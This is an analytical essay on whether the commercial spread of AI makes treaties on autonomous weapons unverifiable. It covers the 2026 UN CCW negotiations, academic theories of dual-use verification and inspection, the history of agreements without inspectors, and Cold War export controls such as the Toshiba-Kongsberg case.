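# Does the commercial spread of AI make autonomous weapons arms control unverifiable?

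## Autonomous weapons, arms control and the treaty talks

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. For example, a soldier might launch a small drone carrying a camera, a computer and an explosive charge towards a valley, with a single instruction to attack tanks. The drone circles while its software compares the camera image with the tank shapes it learned in training, and when the match is close enough, the drone dives. The soldier chose the valley and the kind of target, but nobody chose that particular tank or checked that it was one.

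With a radio link and a pilot, the same airframe becomes a remotely piloted weapon, meaning an uncrewed weapon whose human operator chooses the targets and commands the attacks. The pilot watches the video, decides that the vehicle by the bridge is a tank and steers the drone into it. The wings, motor, camera and charge are unchanged. The difference is mostly software, which nobody can see from outside, and some drones can work either way.

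Much of that hardware and software comes from civilian markets. Many analysts conclude that no state could ever verify another's compliance with a treaty on autonomous weapons, because these components are sold everywhere and have innocent uses. Some of the evidence for this view comes from attempts to stop the sale of such components, which is different from verifying compliance with a treaty.

### Checking a promise and refusing a sale

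Arms control is an agreement between states to limit the development, possession or use of a weapon. Verification is how each party checks that the others are complying. A treaty can require each state to declare what weapons it has and where, and can give foreign inspectors the right to visit those sites and count them. States also monitor each other with satellites, intercepted signals and spies, whether or not a treaty provides for it. Under the 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe, governments declared their tanks, artillery and combat aircraft site by site, and inspectors visited the sites to check. The first American and Soviet limits on strategic missiles, in 1972, involved no inspectors. Each side counted the other's silos by satellite and promised not to interfere with the other's satellites.

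A limit on possessing weapons is easier to verify than a limit on how they are used. Inspectors can count weapons, but to check how one was used they have to reconstruct what happened in an attack, perhaps months later and in a war zone.

An export control legally requires sellers to get their government's permission before selling or sending certain goods, software or knowledge abroad. The buyer need not have promised anything. States coordinate these controls in groups. The United States and its allies used CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, to keep strategic goods from the Soviet bloc until 1994. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a voluntary group of states, has coordinated export controls on arms and dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses) since 1996. Members of the Missile Technology Control Regime, founded in 1987, restrict exports of missiles,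 drones and their parts, most strictly for systems that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres.

The failure of an export control does not test whether an arms control treaty can be verified. Suppose country A forbids its firms to sell thermal cameras to country B, but B's army orders them through a trading company in a third country and gets them within weeks. The export control has failed, but B broke no promise, declared nothing and received no inspectors. If A and B later agree to keep no more than 500 armed drones each, in listed depots open to inspection, an inspector's ability to count the drones will not depend on how B got the cameras.

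The smuggling creates one serious difficulty for inspectors. A state that can buy parts easily can assemble drones at undeclared sites, so inspectors would have to find a hidden stock as well as count a known one. Customs records do not show whether they would find it, and a successful embargo on cameras would not prove that anyone could verify the treaty.

### The talks in Geneva

States discuss autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty with 128 parties and separate protocols for particular kinds of weapon. The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. In 2023 they asked a group of governmental experts to formulate, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). "Instrument"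 here means a text that may or may not become a treaty.

The group met for 30 days over three years and adopted its report on 4 September 2026. Its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, called the result "monumental" when he presented it the following week, according to a machine-made transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Austria's delegate told the same meeting that the outcome was well below expectations because a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute.

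The Washington Post identified the United States and Russia as the delegations behind those cuts. One of the cuts removed a requirement that humans review targets selected by AI, as IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) relayed. *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, a Chinese summary by 谭 (2026) for the Xinhua news agency, adds that the session was closed, with UN cameras off, and that the American and Russian sides each had about ten lawyers, who made changes faster than small delegations could follow.

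The parties then met for the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, from 16 to 21 November 2026. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Magnus Løvold (2026) describes how the wording of the mandate changed during the conference. Earlier in the week, a clear majority had backed a proposal to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. By Friday afternoon this had become a "framework protocol", which nobody seemed able to explain, and later "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about two on Saturday morning, the text on the screen was an undertaking to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, the text said "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer mentioned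 prohibitions.

The expert group has a two-year mandate, for 2027 and 2028, to draft an instrument. The legal news service JURIST reported that the states will wait until the drafting is finished to decide whether the instrument will be binding. A diplomat from a country that favours new law told Reuters that the outcome was "disappointing but could have been much worse" (The News International, *'Killer robots'*, 2026).

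The United States favours voluntary norms, though in a 2025 statement at the UN it called the expert group the best place for multilateral work on autonomous weapons. In June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update its directive on these weapons within 90 days. According to 谭, the government had not published a new version as of late September. The existing directive, from 2023, contains several provisions like those that are no longer in the UN text.

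Russia holds that international humanitarian law, the law governing conduct in war, already covers these weapons. Its delegate told the United Nations meeting in September that he saw no convincing argument for further restrictions, that human control was important, and that each state should decide what form that control takes. Letting each state decide would rule out most verification, because there would be no common standard to check states against.

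Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) also wants binding law, with stricter rules than any in the draft. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposed a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. The ICRC found it hard to picture realistic combat in which such a weapon would not seriously risk breaking the law, for example by killing soldiers who were wounded or surrendering. It would limit the remaining autonomous weapons to targeting objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and radars. Other objects may be military targets only temporarily. For example, a civilian bus that carries troops in the morning may be back in ordinary use by the time the weapon strikes.

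Advocates often cite a count of 98 supportive states, which the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots published halfway through the conference in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. JURIST describes these states more loosely, as "supporting or open to negotiating" such an instrument. The count is a tally of positions, not a vote, and it is not directly comparable with the smaller counts before it. In September 2025, 42 countries had declared the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) reports that a year later 76 states supported moving to negotiations, 70 of them voting parties to the CCW. The November count of 98 may also include states outside the convention. A government that favours binding rules has not necessarily agreed to let foreign inspectors look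 at its drones.

### Compliance in the draft text

The expert group's working text, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dates from December 2025, nine months before the final cuts. It covers weapons that "can identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator". This includes weapons whose target parameters were set by a person, such as the drone over the valley. Under the text, states may not use such a weapon if they cannot anticipate and limit its effects as the law requires. They should restrict its target types, its area, its operating time and the number of attacks it makes on its own, and ensure that someone can switch it off in time or that it can disable itself.

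Under the text, each state carries out every compliance check on itself. It reviews the legality of its own weapons, tests them and trains its own operators. It must also have "effective internal mechanisms" for investigating and reporting incidents that may have broken humanitarian law. The text provides for no declarations of stocks, no inspections and no international body to hear complaints. It encourages states to exchange their practices in legal review, but voluntarily and with regard for national security and "commercial restrictions on proprietary information", so the technology's commercial origin is already a reason to share less under the draft.

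One paragraph was closer to traditional arms control. States were to refrain from manufacturing, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that cannot be used lawfully. They could keep a minimum number for training and for developing countermeasures, but had to destroy those when the need ended. Inspectors know how to look for manufacture, stocks and destruction, although a government could always maintain that all its weapons were lawful. The chair removed the paragraph on 3 September 2026. In the session recorded as United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), he explained that some delegations would not accept "shall", which sounded like a treaty, while "should" risked weakening duties that states already had. He left the paragraph for possible future negotiations. Austria and Brazil regretted its removal, and Armenia regretted that the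 revised draft did not address transfers of such weapons or the risk of their diversion to other users.

The July draft had also required traceability, roughly the ability to work out afterwards how a weapon came to strike what it struck. Human Rights Watch lists it among the deletions from the adopted report, along with predictability, reliability, explainability and all references to design and development. This may be the most damaging cut for verification, because checking compliance with a rule about use requires some record of how the weapon was used.

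The change in the definition, however, could help an inspector, or at least simplify the question an inspector has to answer. On the last day, according to a United Nations transcript, the chair recorded an understanding that the definition depends on what a system can do. The group had considered and rejected wording based on the weapon's design purpose or primary function. A drone that can hunt any tank in a valley is therefore an autonomous weapon even if its army always flies it by hand. A drone that can attack only a particular column its operators have picked out would seem to fall outside the definition. Capability is at least a property of the machine rather than of somebody's intentions. But a definition based on capability also covers a great many ordinary drones that are one software mode away from autonomy.

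At the same session, Turkey stated for the record that the report should not be read as requiring states to share proprietary technology, source code or training data. An inspector trying to establish what a drone can do would probably ask for some of this material. Turkey's statement binds no other state, but it is an early sign that an inspection clause requiring such access would meet resistance.

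The November mandate does not appear to fill the gap. Løvold writes that the states agreed to draw up an instrument with no clear content, and neither he nor JURIST mentions any provision on verification. Supporters of a treaty have not pressed much for verification either. The ICRC did not include inspection when it listed the elements it considered critical and missing from the draft.

The talks do not show that verification is impossible. The CCW has never had an inspectorate for any weapon, so the lack of one for autonomous weapons is normal for the forum. Russia said new rules were unnecessary, and the United States preferred voluntary ones. In these accounts, neither government based its position on the difficulty of verification. Delegates have been arguing over whether to make any commitment at all, and have hardly begun to discuss how to verify one.

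The remaining question is whether the commercial spread of AI makes a treaty on autonomous weapons unverifiable. Armies have drawn on civilian markets before, and governments have tried to control machine tools, cryptography, chemicals, commercial drones, and computers and chips. Only for chemicals did a treaty routinely send international inspectors into civilian factories. The other cases mostly involve export control, so we can learn less about verification from them than their frequent use in the argument suggests. AI models are a newer case, and anyone can copy a published one. Verification also depends on what an inspector could learn from the drone itself and whether an army could prove, after an attack, that a person had been in control.

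## The argument that commercial AI makes a treaty unverifiable

Analysts who think nobody could verify a treaty on autonomous weapons usually begin with the technology's origins. The German Institute for Global and Area Studies (GIGA, 2026) makes the case about as strongly as anyone, arguing that autonomous weapons grow out of civilian AI and that this makes their spread "impossible to monitor". Inspectors of nuclear and chemical weapons can watch special materials and production plants, but the essential part of an autonomous weapon is software, which a programmer can write anywhere, send across a border in seconds and run on hardware that looks civilian.

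The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an advisory body that Congress created, reached a similar conclusion in its final report of March 2021, where it called arms control for AI-enabled weapons "currently technically unverifiable". The commission thought this could change, since it also recommended that the government develop technical means of verifying future agreements. Its conclusion is more than five years old and concerned the tools of the time, so it cannot settle whether such a treaty is unverifiable in principle.

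Spelled out, the argument makes five claims:

1. The capability comes from civilian markets.
2. Military and civilian versions look alike.
3. An inspection close enough to tell them apart would expose secrets.
4. Too many actors hold the technology.
5. An agreement that nobody can verify is not worth having.

The argument against a treaty depends on its last claim, because someone could accept that verification is hopeless and still want a treaty. GIGA calls for binding prohibitions and mechanisms to verify them, which makes little sense if monitoring is impossible.

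### What armies get from civilian markets

Companies do produce most of the advances in AI. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (Lamberth and Scharre, 2023) compares AI to electricity or the internal combustion engine, a general technology with many uses outside war. It is harder to say how much of a working weapon an army can get from these commercial advances.

Armed forces obtain less from civilian AI than people on either side of the debate assume, according to Maaike Verbruggen (2019) in *The Role of Civilian Innovation*. Campaigners cite civilian innovation as a reason to ban autonomous weapons urgently, while opponents cite it as the reason a ban would not work. Little was known about how the transfer happens in practice, so Verbruggen drew on research into technology transfer. Defence ministries and technology firms do business differently and have few personal ties. Many civilian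 engineers resist military work. Google staff, for example, objected to Project Maven, a Pentagon programme for analysing drone video. An army that obtains civilian software must still adapt it to military standards and write the specifically military parts itself. It also needs labelled images of its targets in smoke, in snow and under camouflage nets, which consumer businesses have no reason to collect. Some countries manage the transfer better than others. In Israel, for example, most technology workers have served in the army and know what it needs. Verbruggen concluded that civilian innovation expands what is technically possible but does not automatically make autonomous weapons spread quickly.

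Verbruggen's article predates the full-scale war in Ukraine. In 2023, *The dilemma of dual-use AI*, published in The Ploughshares Monitor, described civilian technologies that armies there had used with apparently minimal alteration, though it added that experts still disagreed about how easily such technologies can be adapted for defence. Small commercial drones have probably become much easier to adapt for combat since she wrote.

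Civilian industry may be less useful for building large, advanced weapons than it once was. *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli 2019) disputes the common view that globalisation and dual-use components let rising powers copy the best weapons easily. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. The F-4 fighter of 1958 ran on 1,000 lines of code, and the F-35 of 2015 on 5.6 million. Each added part can interfere with the others. Engineers learn to fix these problems through long trial and error, and they cannot fully write down what they learn, so a state that steals the blueprints still lacks much of the knowledge it needs to build the weapon.

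Gilli and Gilli compare two attempts to imitate foreign weapons. Imperial Germany matched Britain's *Dreadnought* battleship within a few years, partly by drawing on its civilian industry. China had far more access to foreign technology, but its stealth fighter was still inferior to the American F-22 twenty years after the programme began. Gilli and Gilli argue that civilian factories and skills no longer convert to military production as they did in the First World War, when car makers could switch to aircraft and tanks.

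Their argument is about battleships and stealth fighters, and it applies much less to cheap drones. A stealth aircraft needs a nearly perfect surface, but an army can lose one small drone in three to bad software and send another. So the claim about civilian origins holds for small expendable weapons, but much less for complex ones such as autonomous fighter aircraft. Complex systems should also be easier to monitor, because they need large programmes, specialised plants and years of testing.

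The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2016) recorded a different concern among some delegations in Geneva, that a protocol could hold back civilian innovation. This would be a drawback of a treaty whether or not anyone could verify it.

A technology's civilian origin does not by itself make a treaty unverifiable. Civilian firms also make aircraft, ships and explosives, and states have at times agreed to limit the military versions of all three. Verification depends on whether inspectors can tell the military version from the civilian one, and on what else they learn by looking.

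### Telling military goods from civilian ones

*Dual Use Deception*, by the political scientists Vaynman and Volpe (2023), provides the fullest evidence on this. They observe that every modern arms control agreement limits something with at least some civilian use, so civilian use alone cannot make an agreement fail. They propose two other properties that might cause failure.

Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell the military uses of a technology from its civilian uses. Vaynman and Volpe judge it by how much the military and civilian versions differ physically, whether they are developed separately, whether their users deploy them differently, and how long it takes to convert one into the other. Battleships are easy to distinguish because no merchant ship has their guns and armour, while nuclear technology is hard to distinguish because the plant that enriches uranium for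 a power station can also enrich it for a bomb.

Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use a technology. Vaynman and Volpe judge it by the range of uses and the cost of each additional unit, and they score military and civilian use separately. Integration matters because inspectors may see more than they came to check. In a nuclear plant they learn about little beyond the nuclear programme, but in a drone factory they might learn about every other drone the army flies and about the power systems that make the firm's commercial models competitive.

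Combining the two properties gives four situations. The numbers are the historical episodes that Vaynman and Volpe place in each.

| | Easy to tell apart | Hard to tell apart |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow use | Best prospects: little need for extra monitoring, and little harm from it. 2 episodes: long-range rockets from 1970, space technology until 1970 | Modest prospects: states need intrusive inspections but can tolerate them. 6 episodes, including nuclear and chemical technology |
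| Wide use | Modest prospects: inspections would expose a lot, but states can often do without them. 16 episodes, including warships, aircraft and armoured vehicles | "Dead zone": states need intrusive inspections and cannot tolerate them. 5 episodes: biological technology from 1953, cyber weapons, motor vehicles, space technology from 1970, drones from 2006 |

The data cover 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or weapons platforms. Five changed category over time, which makes 29 episodes. Long-range rockets show how a technology can change category. In 1964, the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a missile freeze. The Soviet space programme and missile force used the same boosters and launch sites, so the United States wanted to inspect both, and the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s, the missiles were in underground silos, while the space rockets had grown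 larger and flew from well-known launch pads. American negotiators stopped asking for inspections, and the two governments agreed on limits.

Military and civilian drones, by contrast, became harder to tell apart. Vaynman and Volpe class the two as distinguishable until 2006, with wide military but narrow civilian use. Competition among makers of small unarmed drones then made them cheap and easy to fly, and their uses multiplied. From 2006, they class drones as hard to distinguish and widely used by both militaries and civilians. States considered limits on drones in this period but agreed to none.

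This is the closest the data come to showing that commerce made a weapon harder to limit. But Vaynman and Volpe count export control groups as arms control agreements, alongside treaties in which states limit their own weapons. Their pre-2006 agreement on drones is most likely the Missile Technology Control Regime, an export control group. If so, the drone data compare an export control with a failed attempt at arms control, and are little evidence about verification in either period.

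The evidence for the dead zone as a whole is also thinner than the total of 29 episodes suggests, because only five fall in it. One of these, biological technology, produced a treaty, though without verification. For motor vehicles, Vaynman and Volpe record no agreement and no sign that states ever considered one, and governments may never have wanted to limit them. Yet they count the absence of an agreement on motor vehicles as strong support for their theory, while treating the absence of one on hypersonic vehicles as neutral. The other three cases are cyber weapons, drones and space technology, and among these Vaynman and Volpe trace the diplomacy in detail only for anti-satellite weapons.

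Chemical technology has the same scores as biological technology after 1953. Military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart in both, and both have narrow military use and wide civilian use. But Vaynman and Volpe put chemical technology outside the dead zone, and of the two, only it has a treaty with inspections. Nobody could therefore have predicted from the scores alone which technology would be subject to inspections.

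Vaynman and Volpe's data cover only technologies that can serve as a weapon or platform on their own. They exclude components, technologies that enhance other weapons, support functions such as communications and cryptology, and the means of production. The results therefore do not cover machine tools, cryptography or computer chips. Including the excluded technologies would have seemed to strengthen the theory, because most would be hard to distinguish and widely used, and no international agreement limits them. Vaynman and Volpe left them out partly because that support could have been misleading, since states have little to gain from limiting such things together and might have made no agreement anyway.

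Vaynman and Volpe still end by forecasting that efforts to control AI "will face insurmountable challenges". They argue that any sign of military purpose will probably lie in source code, which states will not show each other because the same AI will run through their other weapons and their industries. But they describe AI as an "enabling technology", and their own rules exclude such technologies from the data, so the forecast extends their theory to a case they did not test. It also concerns military AI in general, whereas a treaty on autonomous weapons would limit one class of weapon and would not cover logistics software or image analysis. They suggest that states might do better to regulate behaviour than possession of AI.

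### Two kinds of likeness

Distinguishability in this sense means how easily military goods can be told apart from civilian ones. A treaty that bans autonomous weapons but permits remotely piloted ones raises a different problem, because both are military.

Suppose a state builds all its drones in one army arsenal, with processors of its own design and no commercial parts. The drones would be clearly military, but an inspector looking at one from outside still could not tell whether it picks its own targets or waits for a pilot's command, because the difference lies in the software. Commerce did not cause this problem, and even a perfect embargo on civilian components would not remove it.

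Commercial diffusion does make military drones resemble civilian ones. It also makes autonomy cheaper to add, since small processors and ready-made image recognition are on sale everywhere, so more piloted drones can run the software. But writers who present the spread of commercial drones as proof that nobody can verify limits on autonomy confuse the problem of telling military drones from civilian ones with the problem of telling autonomous drones from piloted ones. GIGA cites Iran's drone programme as its example of commercial technology defeating control, yet its own table of weapons lists Iran's best-known attack drone, the Shahed-136, as having a human in the loop. Iran's success in buying parts does not show whether an inspector could tell an autonomous Shahed from any other.

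What inspectors would have to check depends on what the treaty limits. Under a cap on all armed drones, they would not need to know how the drones choose targets, and their main worry would be undeclared production in civilian factories. Under a ban on autonomous drones alone, they would also have to examine how declared drones choose targets. In *Stepping back from the brink*, Sauer describes a third possibility, which he regards as the common expectation. Under it, new law would require meaningful human control over the use of force without prohibiting a category of weapon. Inspectors would then have to find out what people did, and a drone's resemblance to other machines would matter less.

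### What inspectors would learn

A deep enough inspection can overcome either likeness, but the objection is that no state would allow one. The theory behind this objection comes from *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019). Inspectors who can see enough to establish that a state is complying can often see other things, such as where its defences are weak, so becoming more transparent may make the state less secure.

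Their model has one state that might arm in secret and another that watches it. In each period, the first state can spend *k* on a weapons programme, which succeeds with probability *λ*. If the programme has not yet succeeded, the second state detects it with probability *τ*. An agreement creates a surplus *S*, the value that both sides together save by avoiding an arms race or a war. Without inspections, an agreement can hold if

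*δ*[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)]*S* ≥ *δλG* − *k*

Here *G* is what the first state would gain from having the new weapon, compared with being caught and punished, and *δ* is a discount on the future. The left side is the most that this state can expect to lose by cheating. It loses the benefits of the agreement if the other state detects the programme, or if the programme succeeds and everyone sees the weapon. The right side is what it expects to gain, minus the cost.

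If, for illustration, *λ* = 0.2, *S* = 10, *G* = 30 and *k* = 1, with no discounting, the expected gain from cheating is 0.2 × 30 − 1 = 5 and the expected loss is 2 + 8*τ*. The agreement then holds only if *τ*, the watching state's chance per period of catching a programme that has not yet succeeded, is at least 37.5%.

If satellites and spies cannot bring *τ* up to the minimum needed for detection, inspections can raise it. When inspections reveal only whether a state is complying, an agreement is always possible in the model, however strong the temptation to cheat. When they also reveal military weaknesses, *τ* has a ceiling above which the inspecting state would do better to exploit what it has learned. An agreement with inspections is then possible only if the minimum needed for detection is below this ceiling.

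Military aircraft between the world wars are the closest of Coe and Vaynman's cases to commercial drones. American officials ruled out limits on the grounds that nobody could verify where the civilian aircraft industry ended and military use began. Yet Allied supervisors had been drawing that line in defeated Germany, and British and French officials believed the supervision worked. Britain refused to accept anything similar at home. The Admiralty feared that inspectors would discover how far its stocks of war material had dwindled, and a minister spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard". Inspectors were necessary because airliners resembled bombers, but Britain refused them to hide a military shortage that it would have had even without civilian aviation.

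Commercial and military secrets can also be hard to separate. In 1984, the Reagan administration told Congress that a comprehensive ban on anti-satellite weapons was impossible to verify, because satellites and spacecraft with other missions could also attack. It said that inspecting them could create an unacceptable risk by disclosing sensitive information. Vaynman and Volpe read this as concern for both military and civilian uses of space. Inspecting drone software would raise both concerns, because the firm would want to protect its code and the army would fear that an enemy who knew what the drone recognises could learn to disguise its tanks.

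Negotiators can sometimes reduce the problem by narrowing inspections. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections to verify a ban on intermediate-range missiles. Moscow refused, and American officials came to realise that they could not accept the proposal either, because it would have let Soviet inspectors into their most sensitive plants. The 1987 treaty included a narrower arrangement that gave inspectors access to a single production facility, where a sensor showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing technical details of other missiles. Washington knew that the system could miss some violations but judged that it would catch enough.

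Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, doubts that better technology will always help in this way. He writes about monitoring large AI training runs rather than inspecting weapons, but the same difficulty applies to both. Software that finds violations in inspection data can also find secrets in it, and better tools could find secrets in the same data years later. A state that expects this will hand over less data, so the other side will be less sure of compliance and will ask for more access. Daley wants inspection systems that separate the finding about compliance from all other information, and that let the inspected state check what information left the building. He says that whether this can work against a determined government is conjecture.

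Inspection therefore does risk exposing secrets, but it is unproven that inspecting drones would have to expose them. The missile sensor worked because a banned missile differed physically from a permitted one, while a drone's autonomy may not involve any outward physical difference.

### The number of actors

Many states and armed groups could build a simple autonomous weapon. Lamberth and Scharre treat this as a real obstacle, because an agreement is more likely to succeed when fewer countries need to join, and the main Cold War treaties needed only two. GIGA also points to insurgents and private military companies, which are not parties to treaties between states.

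The number of actors affects who has to join an agreement more than whether anyone can verify it. An inspector who can establish what is in Belgium's depots can still do so when forty other armies also have drones. More parties require more inspectors and a larger budget, but states have managed to provide both for the chemical weapons treaty, which nearly all of them have joined.

How much a hidden stock matters also depends on its size. Coe and Vaynman note that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs looser monitoring than a total ban, because a secret bomb changes the balance less when the state already has a hundred. By the same reasoning, a militia with twenty homemade drones endangers the people near it but gives two governments little reason to abandon a treaty with each other. An army that could convert a civilian production line and make 100,000 drones in a few months would give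 them a strong reason, and inspectors might discover the conversion too late for anyone to respond. Commercial manufacturing hinders verification most by letting one country produce weapons quickly and in large numbers, regardless of how many other countries have the technology.

### Agreements without inspectors

Sceptics of arms control have a serious reason for insisting on verification. The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP, 2026), an American research institute, argues that Washington is usually reluctant to confront opponents over violations and keeps honouring agreements long after they have stopped, so only the honest side is restrained. The Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme, which violated a treaty that had no inspections, shows how large a hidden violation can be. But NIPP objects largely to Washington's failure to act on violations it knows about, which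 more inspectors would not fix.

Governments also disagree about how much verification is enough. Daley recalls that in early 1963, during negotiations for a nuclear test ban, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Seismographs could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, and both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt to accept, not seismologists' calculations. The treaty that the two governments signed that year banned all nuclear tests except underground ones, the kind that needed inspectors.

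States have often signed arms control agreements that include no oversight. At a two-day research event, Wan, Tefera and colleagues sorted 128 agreements from Uppsala University's arms control database, dating from 1817 to 2021, for *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (2026). They grouped the agreements by the oversight each provides: independent verification, reports by the states themselves, consultation, or none. The largest group, nearly 40% of the agreements, had none.

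That is good evidence that governments find unverified agreements worth signing, but weak evidence that the agreements work, because Wan and colleagues do not report how well states complied. Compliance can also sometimes be checked even when an agreement has no oversight provisions. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 provided for no inspections because a battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and spies and newspapers could report on it. Wan and colleagues also count the SALT agreements, which include the 1972 missile limits, as part of an era of "independent inspection", although those agreements involved no inspectors.

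The same data show that states made 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. This halt also affected nuclear weapons, so commercial diffusion cannot be the main reason for it. Wan and colleagues attribute it to politics, because such agreements need trust between states at a time when both feel vulnerable. Vaynman's own later work also looks beyond technology. According to New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), a summary of her book of that name, uncertainty from a change of leader or social unrest can make arms control between adversaries possible.

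Three bans on particular weapons offer a closer comparison. The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers is part of the CCW, which has no inspectors. It prohibits the use of lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness, but does not limit the power of lasers, which are sold commercially. Lamberth and Scharre consider the ban successful so far. The ban depends on what a laser was designed to do, and the expert group on autonomous weapons rejected design purpose as a basis for its own definition.

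The treaties banning anti-personnel landmines (1997) and cluster munitions (2008) do not require inspections either, though states must report on the destruction of their stocks. Lamberth and Scharre think complete bans like these have done well partly because they are simple. A soldier who finds a landmine in a member state's depot does not have to work out how it was meant to be used.

Both treaties have recently lost members. Lithuania left the cluster munitions treaty in March 2025, the first state to do so. Between December 2025 and February 2026, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland left the landmine treaty. All five border Russia, which never joined either treaty, and cited the threat from Russia as their reason for leaving. Ukraine, already at war, announced in 2025 that it was suspending its participation in the landmine treaty, which has no provision for suspension.

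Poor verification was not why these states left. They withdrew openly, by the procedure in the treaties, and did not accuse other members of hiding mines. Inspections in Finland and Poland would not have changed those governments' decisions, because the mines that worried them belonged to a country that had not agreed to give them up. Lamberth and Scharre cite a study of 48 wars between states by the political scientist James Morrow, who found that a violation of the laws of war by one side almost always led to violations by the other, and that "unilateral restraint is rare".

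An unverified agreement can therefore have some value, but these bans offer only limited encouragement to supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons. Lamberth and Scharre conclude that arms control succeeds most often with weapons that are not especially valuable. Armies had little use for blinding lasers, but they have a great deal of use for a drone that can still find its target after the enemy has jammed the radio link. A state that gives up such a weapon will want to know whether its rival has done the same, and the rival's word or a report on its own stocks may not be enough.

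## Machine tools: from Soviet propellers to Russian missiles

A machine tool shapes metal. A lathe spins the workpiece against a blade, a milling machine moves a spinning cutter across it, and a machining centre combines several of these operations. In a computer-controlled machine, a dedicated computer called the controller turns a program into signals for the motors that move the cutter and the metal. The machine can then make the same part over and over, day and night, often to within a few hundredths of a millimetre.

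An axis is a direction in which the machine can move or turn. A three-axis machine moves left and right, forwards and back, and up and down. To reach another side of the part, the operator has to stop the machine, unclamp the part and turn it, losing some accuracy each time. A five-axis machine adds two rotations and controls all five movements at once, so the cutter can follow a twisted surface, such as that of a turbine blade or ship propeller, without stopping.

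The same machine therefore has both civilian and military customers. *Critical Technology Assessment of Five Axis Simultaneous Control Machine Tools* (Watts, Bolton and Miller, 2009), a study for the US Commerce Department, lists civilian products including aircraft parts, car parts, moulds for shoe soles and equipment for artificially inseminating cattle. The military products include quiet submarine propellers, gyroscope parts for missiles and components of nuclear weapons. The machine cuts whatever shape the program describes, so a government that wants to keep it out of a rival's arms factories has to control who buys it.

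### How CoCom worked

CoCom, the Western export control committee, began work in Paris on 1 January 1950. By 1984 its 15 members were Japan and most of the NATO countries. They kept three secret lists, covering nuclear goods, munitions and dual-use goods. All members had to agree before an item could be added to a list or a member could sell a restricted item as an exception.

Each government, rather than the committee, licensed exports. It wrote the lists into its own rules, judged its own exporters' applications and policed its own ports. CoCom had no treaty behind it and could not punish a member that ignored it. *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident* (Wrubel, 1989) describes a permanent staff of about a dozen with a budget of roughly $500,000 a year. Members also interpreted the lists differently. A US government paper from the early 1980s, now in the CIA's online archive, conceded that the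 United States might be stricter about machine tools than some of its allies.

In 1976 an American firm, Cyril Bath, wanted to sell the Soviet Union ten metal-forming presses. The US government refused, then changed its mind because a French company was already selling similar presses, and asked CoCom for an exception. CoCom turned the request down because France had never admitted to the sales. The Soviet Union got its presses from France, which had not asked CoCom for permission.

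### The Toshiba-Kongsberg sale

Around 1980, the Soviet Union learned from John Walker's spy ring in the US Navy that the Americans could track its submarines by the noise of their propellers. To make them quieter, it needed machines that could cut smoother, more precise blades. Tekmashimport, a Soviet trading organisation with KGB links, approached Wako Koeki, a small Japanese trading company with an office in Moscow. Wako Koeki brought in Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the electronics group Toshiba.

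In 1981, Toshiba Machine agreed to supply four nine-axis milling machines for $17.4 million. According to King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014), each machine stood two storeys high, weighed more than 220 tonnes and could shape a propeller nine metres across. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned arms company, supplied the controllers and the software. Toshiba Machine sold through its usual export broker, C. Itoh, so that the sale would look routine.

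CoCom's rules prohibited selling the Soviet bloc machines with three or more independent axes. Toshiba Machine therefore told Japan's trade ministry, MITI, that it was exporting a two-axis model to an electricity utility in Leningrad. Kongsberg told the Norwegian trade ministry that its controllers would run simpler machines. Both ministries issued licences. The two-axis model did not appear in Toshiba's sales brochures, but nobody at MITI queried it, and no Japanese official noticed that the machines at the port differed from those on the licence. At the time, MITI had 34 inspectors for CoCom rules, and Norway had six licensing officials.

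The machines went to a shipyard in Leningrad, where two were in place by December 1983. Soviet engineers visited Japan four times to check them, and Japanese and Norwegian engineers made six trips to install them. Toshiba Machine also sold the yard four five-axis machines for about $10.7 million, this time describing them as drilling machines.

Japanese officials said that the sales came to light through attempted blackmail. In December 1985, the manager of Wako Koeki's Moscow office threatened to reveal them unless someone paid him. Nobody did, and he wrote to CoCom. Pentagon officials said that they had pieced the story together from clues. A licensing check did not expose the fraud in either account. The public learned of it on 27 April 1987 from a Detroit newspaper.

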